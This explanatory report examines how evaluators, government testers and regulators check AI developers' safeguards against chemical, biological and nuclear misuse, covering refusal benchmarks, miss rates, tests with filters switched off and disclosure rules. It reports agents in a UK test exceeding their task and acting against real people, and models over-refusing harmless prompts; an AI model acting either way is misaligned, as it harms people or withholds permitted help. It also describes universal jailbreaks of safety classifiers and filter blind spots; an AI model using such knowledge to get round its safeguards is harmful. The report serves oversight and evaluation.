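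Good test questions are also hard to share. Published questions may help attackers, and developers may train on them, so that later scores measure memory. But when testers withhold questions, readers have to trust the testers' judgment about what is hazardous. LatchBio has published 2 of its 107 tasks. SecureBio gives its prompts to developers and vetted researchers on request, but has kept some back to detect whether a model has trained on the rest. Scale AI publishes one set and keeps another private for the same reason.

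Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of their 15 plainly harmful prompts but published a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if even one character of the prompt changes. A researcher who later gets the prompts through an approved channel can confirm that they are the ones used in the study. This is only a partial solution, because another expert still has to read the prompts to judge whether they were good ones. That expert reading matters here because BioSecBench-Refusal, RefusalBench and BioTIER are all preprints, which researchers can release before peer review.

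SecureBio's funding shows how hard it is to be fully independent in such a small field. Several AI firms and two philanthropic funders helped pay for BioTIER. SecureBio says no funder influenced the prompts, the analysis or the paper.

A product can change while its name stays the same. Between the two BioTIER runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose by 28 points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's rate barely changed. All four still answered nearly as many of the harmless prompts as before. LatchBio likewise found that the version of Grok 4.6 available during its latest tests did significantly better than earlier versions. A buyer or regulator who relies on a single score could therefore be wrong about the product in use.

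Outsiders can track changes in safeguards by repeating the same test regularly and recording the date, the access route and any version number. SecureBio plans to do so with a public tracker of refusal rates. Repeated tests can show that a safeguard has weakened even if the developer doesn't announce it. To tell whether the developer changed the filter, retrained the model or moved the threshold, outsiders would need to compare the results with a published record of the developer's changes.

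## Checks by evaluators, auditors and regulators

Someone who tests a public product usually has to guess which layer stopped a request. Developers give a few evaluators access that customers never get, which lets them see which layer it was. These evaluators have produced the best outside evidence on CBRN filters so far, but very little of it consists of miss rates, and the developers themselves published the findings from the government tests. Regulators have begun to require large developers to write down some of what they know.

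### What special access adds

The most useful thing a developer can provide is a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, which evaluators call "helpful-only" or "railfree". Evaluators can compare it with the ordinary product to see what the safeguards withhold. If the version without safeguards can't do a hazardous task, the ordinary product's refusal to do it prevents little.

Testing a model with its safeguards off also gives indirect evidence about its training data. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the model that succeeded GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's flagship in November. With the deployed biology filters off, an early variant scored about 61% on the questions it answered in a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model had kept or worked out enough virology to beat the experts, whatever OpenAI removed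 from the training data. An evaluator would have to examine the data to learn more.

An evaluator who can test the filter separately from the model can calculate its miss rate and false alarm rate without the model's refusals affecting the results. Access to the filter's scores is more useful still. For example, if a filter blocks requests that score 0.5 or higher, it will miss harmful requests that score 0.48 and 0.02. An evaluator who sees only the filter's decisions can't distinguish these misses, but one who sees the scores can tell that a slightly lower threshold would catch the first, while the second needs a better classifier. With scores for a whole test set, the evaluator can calculate both error rates at every threshold and judge whether the developer chose a sensible one.

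An evaluator who can read the developer's test set can count the items, check the labels, look for near-duplicates and judge whether the requests resemble an attacker's. Without this access, a published rate is hard to interpret, even if the developer calculated it carefully.

Logs show whether the filter is running. If a product handles 10 million requests in a day and the filter records only 9.4 million scores, either the log is incomplete or 600,000 requests did not go through the filter. Test prompts sent through the public app would not have exposed the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms, but this comparison probably would have, because those platforms had plenty of traffic and no scores.

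This kind of access is also dangerous because it gives more people an unrestricted model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one evaluation went well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most evaluations around the start of October. The incident did not involve CBRN filters, but a developer could reasonably ask any evaluator for similar precautions before giving it an unrestricted model.

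### One model, several configurations

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to the ideal experiment for separating the layers. It tested variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. In one benchmark, an agent received hazardous biology tasks with many steps:

| Configuration | Requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
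| Deployed filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Deployed filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

In the first version, the deployed filters did nearly all of the blocking. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this benchmark with their filters off, so the model's own refusals had become far weaker on these tasks. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version. A tester with an ordinary account would have seen only the last row, which would have looked the same before and after the update.

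If OpenAI had released the first version and its filter had missed 3% of such requests, the model would have complied with 0.03 × 0.979, or about 2.9%, of the total. With the updated version, that share would be close to zero if the benchmark represents real requests well. The model's refusals matter even if the filter never misses, because OpenAI may switch filters off for vetted users.

OpenAI's system card mentions a problem that may or may not be the same one. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". That sentence doesn't show whether resistance fell by two points or, as in SecureBio's benchmark, refusals fell from 100% to 2.1%.

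SecureBio had access to the models from 26 October and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the models, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio published a summary and a full technical report on 2 December, so customers could not read the findings until 15 days after the release.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a launch candidate and a railfree version of it. SecureBio had tested earlier OpenAI models in similar ways. It had eight days in April 2026 to test GPT-5.5, with the API's biology filter off throughout. Tests with the filter off show what would happen if harmful content got past it, but not how often the filter misses such content.

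### Government testers

AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the company's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguard layers so that AISI could test the others. The testing covered ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

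AISI found universal jailbreaks that worked against the monitoring systems, and it produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers and repaired its policy enforcement. It also fixed configuration faults that had let content pass without triggering moderation, which a test of the classifier alone wouldn't have found.

OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, which would probably get an ordinary attacker banned. OpenAI had disabled bans for AISI's testers so they could continue. This is fairly good evidence that the filters and account monitoring work in combination, but weaker evidence for the filters alone, which determined experts could apparently still defeat. OpenAI doesn't give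 the number of flags, the hours AISI spent or a miss rate.

On the same day, Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which says that AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection from none to full, direct access to classifier scores, details of the design and a record of known weaknesses. The agencies found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching them.

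Anthropic's bounty participants attacked without seeing the scores, and some of the filters they faced held up for thousands of hours. The government teams' success shows that a filter can survive a large bounty and still have serious weaknesses. But these teams had expertise, scores and design documents, so a member of the public might not have been able to do the same.

In both cases the company wrote the public account. Both companies acknowledge in their posts that the testers succeeded, and there are good reasons not to publish the details. But readers learn only which problems the companies fixed, not whether any others remained. The agencies could publish a short statement giving the versions tested, the hours spent and the number of universal jailbreaks still working at the end. Readers would learn much more from it, and it wouldn't help an attacker much.

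The US government has also helped to build a filter, Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons content. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude and then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels.

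The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) must have been harmful. If there were 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 4%. In real traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about the news when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the headlines, and a later review step identified them as harmless.

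At the time, Anthropic used the classifier to monitor part of Claude's traffic and described it as experimental, so it doesn't show whether the company's current blocking filters cover nuclear content. But the 5.2% miss rate is unusual among published figures because a government body with access to classified knowledge checked the labels used to calculate it.

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its newest public work on chemistry is DualChem, a benchmark of 600 dual-use chemistry questions that Scale AI released in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Across roughly 30 models, accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as dual use. Scale keeps the questions private so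 that developers can't train on them. DualChem could be useful for testing filters, but these results don't separate the effect of filters from that of other safeguards.

The British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so as much as two-thirds of the lab's money could come from these two companies. If the lab ever judges their filters, control over publication would be especially important, though the funding wouldn't make its findings wrong.

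### A common standard for biological safeguards

These evaluators all measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published a proposal for dealing with this, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper argues that developers increasingly rely on safeguards, but nobody has an agreed way to judge whether they work, compare them between models or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. An earlier paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also described a measurement problem. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) did not name an ideal combination of safeguards because measuring their resilience was still a research problem.

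The GovAI report recommends that developers:

1. report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and false alarm rates on harmless prompts;
2. report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do;
3. judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model;
4. specify how safeguards must strengthen as the model becomes more helpful to an attacker, even within one capability tier;
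5. report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings;
6. introduce access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable;
7. add other oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions for those researchers.

Most of these recommendations would fill gaps in current disclosures. The third would require xAI to replace "some deployment surfaces" with a list of those surfaces and a result for each. The fourth would require Anthropic to explain when a model moves from its narrower biology filter to the broader one.

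The first recommendation is harder to follow safely, because a detailed breakdown of results would show attackers, as well as the public, where the filters are weak. A developer could publish results for a few broad categories and give the detailed ones to a regulator or evaluator, but the public would then have to trust that the recipient had read them.

Recent measurements support the fifth recommendation. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of public products since October. On 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts, some of which were close to the boundary with hazardous ones. A week later it answered 56.7%, and it still refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts. Anthropic had said it was reducing false alarms, and the results suggest it did so without letting more harmful requests through, at least when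 they didn't use jailbreaks. BioTIER doesn't test jailbreaks, which could have become easier.

Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts, by contrast, fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month, and it also answered slightly more harmless prompts. At those rates, it would have answered about 46 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts at the start and 80 at the end. SecureBio traces both models' changes to blocks at the API, which suggests that the developers altered their deployed filters rather than the models. A system card published at launch would not show either change.

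The GovAI report hasn't been peer reviewed and represents its authors' views, not the institute's. It says that today's evaluations concentrate on the model and neglect other layers, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all the layers into "safeguard levels", each intended to be adequate against certain kinds of attacker. These levels would be more useful than a single grade, since a system that stops a lone novice may not stop a trained team.

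An earlier standard shows why reporting rules need to mention safeguards specifically. In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed how developers should report chemical and biological tests in system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each included useful details the others omitted. But STREAM began with benchmarks of what models can do, so a company could report those perfectly without saying anything about its filter.

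### The 2025 verdict on developers' evidence

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, August 2025) compared what four developers had published. It is one commentator's judgment, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had set out a reasonable plan and published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though neither had made a complete case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing and had not specified that its classifiers blocked harmful answers. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

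Stein-Perlman also doubted xAI's claim that its model refused nearly all harmful requests, because he knew of a kind of direct request that the model answered. He acknowledged that xAI might have drawn its rules narrowly on purpose. He wrote that some safeguards at the stronger companies looked adequate "if enabled", but that it was unclear whether they were always on. Anthropic's filters were off on its feedback platforms when he wrote this, and they stayed off for about eight more months.

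Documents from 2026 have changed this comparison, though not its order. Anthropic has published much more about how its classifiers work and has disclosed a failure of its own, but its summaries for current models don't include a miss rate. OpenAI has let SecureBio test the same model with different layers switched off and publish the results, which is a clear improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI bases its claim of robustness on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing, and it reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work. These methods are sensible, but they don't measure how often the deployed filter fails.

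Google DeepMind's paper on probes is about cyberattacks, and the clearest public sign that Gemini has a biology filter came from SecureBio's tests. xAI briefly improved the most by publishing miss rates for Grok 4.1, but then stopped publishing them. Stein-Perlman's ranking still seems about right at the end of 2026. Outsiders have supplied much of the new evidence on the two weaker companies.

He considered theft of the weights a bigger problem than misuse through a developer's own service. Even a perfect deployed filter does not help against theft.

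### What the rules require

Special access has so far depended on developers' goodwill. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the tests, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. It wants the US government to require independent biological tests for models the government buys, and to protect developers from some liability if they submit to testing and fix the problems it reveals. SecureBio is an evaluator and would benefit from such a policy, but its own experience supports the complaint.

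It also describes what can happen without agreed evidence. After Anthropic released Fable, officials raised concerns in informal talks that people could get around its safeguards against cyberattacks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide until the department lifted the restriction. The public had no measurement for judging whether the concerns were justified.

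Existing rules require developers to document a lot, but the rules whose terms are clear don't specifically require them to include a filter's miss rate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers catastrophic risk. The definition quoted in xAI's framework includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

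The public can read these documents, minus redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. A developer that has measured a miss rate may include it in the summary, but the law doesn't require it. xAI says its framework complies with the law, and its cards for Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6, all from 2026, don't give a miss rate. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming that filters "remain deployed" could now break the law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition mainly covers actual harm, stolen weights that lead to injury, and models escaping control, so a filter that was off for months without known harm probably wouldn't count.

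The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, which includes CBRN risk. The report covers the model's evaluations, its safeguards and their limitations. The code calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks but doesn't prescribe how to measure this, so the report includes a miss rate only if the developer uses one to make its case. The public gets at most a summary of the report. Signatories also commit, with some exceptions, to giving independent evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which is closer to special access than anything in California's law.

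New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, requiring a published framework and reports on new models, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The public sees the framework, and a state office receives the incident reports. The act doesn't specifically mention the miss rate either.

Audits become mandatory in Illinois in 2028, which should give outside auditors at least some internal evidence. How much the audits reveal about filters depends on their scope. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will look for a miss rate only if the framework promises one. For example, an auditor could confirm that xAI keeps to its limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted queries without testing the filter separately.

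On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor and the committee would see the evidence, but the reported terms don't mention publication or miss rates.

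**Embedded evaluators.** Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Embedding evaluators could be the most valuable of these measures for CBRN filters, because they could compare logs with traffic every week instead of testing a prototype once. It will help the public much less if the evaluators need the company's permission to publish.

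Other states may follow. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification bodies. These bodies would test systems that developers submit voluntarily and give a seal of approval to those that pass. The seal would mean little to a buyer unless it stated the date, the version and the product surfaces it covers.

### Typical claims and how to check them

The common claim "no universal jailbreak found" depends heavily on how a universal jailbreak is defined. Anthropic defines a highly effective universal jailbreak as one that extracts detailed and accurate information for "the majority of questions within a domain". Its first bounty required answers to all ten questions, which nobody got. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six, which is a majority, though those answers may not have been detailed enough to meet Anthropic's definition. The claim can therefore be true under the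 bounty's requirement but doubtful under that definition.

Claims about training data are even harder to check because few developers say what they did. Stanford CRFM is a research centre that scores developers on disclosure. Its *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI zero both for describing how it processes training data and for naming an independent body with access to that data. A zero means only that the centre found no disclosure.

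The table covers these claims and several others from developers' documents. The last column counts only checks with published results.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence | Has anyone outside checked it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We filter training data" | Domains targeted, share of text removed, and knowledge tests with safeguards off, ideally against an unfiltered twin | Developer | Not for the commercial models discussed here. SecureBio measured what GPT-6.2 Astra knows, not what OpenAI removed |
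| "Filters remain deployed" | Version history, logs from every product surface compared with total traffic, and known test prompts sent through each surface | Developer, and partly the cloud companies that resell the model | Partly. SecureBio's repeated tests detect blocks at the API, but no check of the logs is known |
| "No universal jailbreak found" | Definition used, filter version, hours spent, testers' skill and access, and near misses | Developer and testers | Partly. AISI and CAISI found universal jailbreaks in 2025 versions; no comparable result is known for the newest filters |
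| "Miss rate 3%" | Number and source of test requests, who labelled them, filter version, results under attack, and the false alarm rate at the same threshold | Developer | Not for xAI's figure for Grok 4.1. NNSA checked the labels behind Anthropic's 5.2% for nuclear content |
| "The system refuses 100% of dangerous requests" | The same test with each layer switched off in turn, and the number of requests | Developer, and evaluators with special access | Yes, for GPT-6.2 Astra on one SecureBio benchmark |
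| "Fewer false alarms, same protection" | Both error rates for the old and new filters on the same requests, including jailbreaks | Developer | Partly. SecureBio's results for Claude Opus 5.5 support it for plain requests |
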